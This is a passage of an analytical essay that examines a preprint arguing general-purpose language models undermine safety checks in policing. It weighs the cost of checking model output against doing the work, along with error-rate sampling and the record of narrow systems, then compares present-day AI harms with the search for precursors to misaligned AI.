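Relins and Birks think that the move to general-purpose AI has removed the conditions that made safety checks possible. Their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is about policing, where forces want to use language models to summarise intelligence, draft reports and decide which calls are urgent.

Developers of a narrow system have to define the task, collect examples with right answers and measure errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups or examine which inputs influenced a decision. Because the task stays the same, a study of one face-recognition system helps a police force judge another. Narrow systems are also expensive to build, so there are few enough for regulators to follow.

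A general model needs no labelled examples for a new task, so an organisation can start using it without any right answers to test it against. Steinhardt's second finding has come true, and one result is the loss of these answers, which the old method produced as a useful by-product. For open-ended writing, people may not even agree on what a right answer is. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, which found that AI-written code often passed automatic tests but was still unfit for use, even though code is one of the easiest kinds of output to check.

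Relins and Birks argue that a person who reviews a narrow system's risk score adds something different, such as knowledge of the circumstances. But when a model writes a whole analysis, the reviewer can find its errors only by working out the correct analysis, which is the work the model was supposed to save. They conclude that an organisation cannot save all of that work and still have meaningful oversight.

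This holds only if checking costs as much as doing. Let d be the time a person needs to do a task, c the time needed to check the model's version, and a the share of versions that are right. If the person redoes every wrong one, using the model saves time when

c + (1 − a) × d < d, that is, when c < a × d.

If an analysis takes a person 60 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check, and the model is right 80% of the time, each analysis takes an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes with the model. If checking means redoing the analysis, checking also takes 60 minutes and the average rises to 72 minutes, so the organisation would be better off without the model.

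For some tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in order takes 24 divisions, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A detective given a list of the passages in a case file that mention a blue van can look up each one in seconds.

But the detective cannot tell from the list whether the model missed a passage; someone has to search the file again to find out. A summary with no false statements can still mislead a supervisor by leaving out the one threat that mattered. The argument is therefore strong for omissions and much weaker for false statements that come with a source.

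An organisation can also estimate a model's error rate without checking all of its output. It could have experts independently summarise 300 of its 30,000 case files and compare their work with the model's. If they found no serious omissions, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%. Relins and Birks would answer that experts may disagree about what is serious, and that a new version of the model would need a new test. Both points are right, but they make assurance harder rather than impossible. If a police force only wants the model to sort calls into five categories, it can define right answers just as it would for a narrow system.

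Relins and Birks also describe the era of narrow systems rather generously. Evidence about Epic's sepsis model did not carry over well from one hospital to the next, and radiologists accepted wrong grades from a supposed AI system even though each grade was a single number. Relins and Birks do acknowledge that narrow systems in criminal justice often failed. The real advantage of those systems was that outsiders could prove the failures by comparing the outputs with a right answer.

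The paper recommends that police forces use a narrow tool where one would do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed tests for policing tasks. The first recommendation is easy to defend, but the second may be too broad, since it would also stop uses for which a force could build a good test itself.

### Harms that are not rehearsals

All these positions use narrow systems as evidence about general ones. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe instead examined real incidents to reply to the 2016 paper that used the example of a cleaning robot. That paper treated accidents as departures from the designer's intentions, and they found that this vocabulary described only some of the problems. They argued that a full account must also include the people and institutions around the system.

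A broader objection to the search for precursors is that the harm a failure causes matters whatever the failure implies about future AI. Ranking failures by what they predict would put Robodebt, which wrongly accused people, near the bottom because its formula involved no machine learning, even though it harmed far more people than most AI failures have. A coin-collecting agent that harmed nobody would rank much higher.

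The ranking can also distort how people describe a case. An engineer looking for a precursor to misaligned AI may see the American health software as an example of a badly chosen target and think that changing the target solves the problem, even though Black patients would still have poorer access to care.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach similar priorities by a different argument. If AI is a normal technology, they write, people and organisations will cause discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power by using it to pursue their own interests, so these harms matter far more than catastrophic accidents. Someone who accepts Bostrom's or Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would reject this ranking, because a harm that ends humanity would outweigh all the others even at a fairly low probability.

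Addressing present harms and preventing future ones conflict less in research than in the allocation of money and attention. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health software helped the software's developer reduce a real bias, and it is also one of the clearest demonstrations of what can go wrong with a proxy objective. But a regulator with ten investigators cannot assign all of them to both present and future harms.

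Raji and Dobbe's approach may also improve forecasts. An analyst who studied only the software in the Tempe crash would learn that it kept reclassifying a pedestrian, a fault that a later system might not have. The company decided to remove the second operator and switch off the emergency braking, and another company could make similar decisions with any technology.
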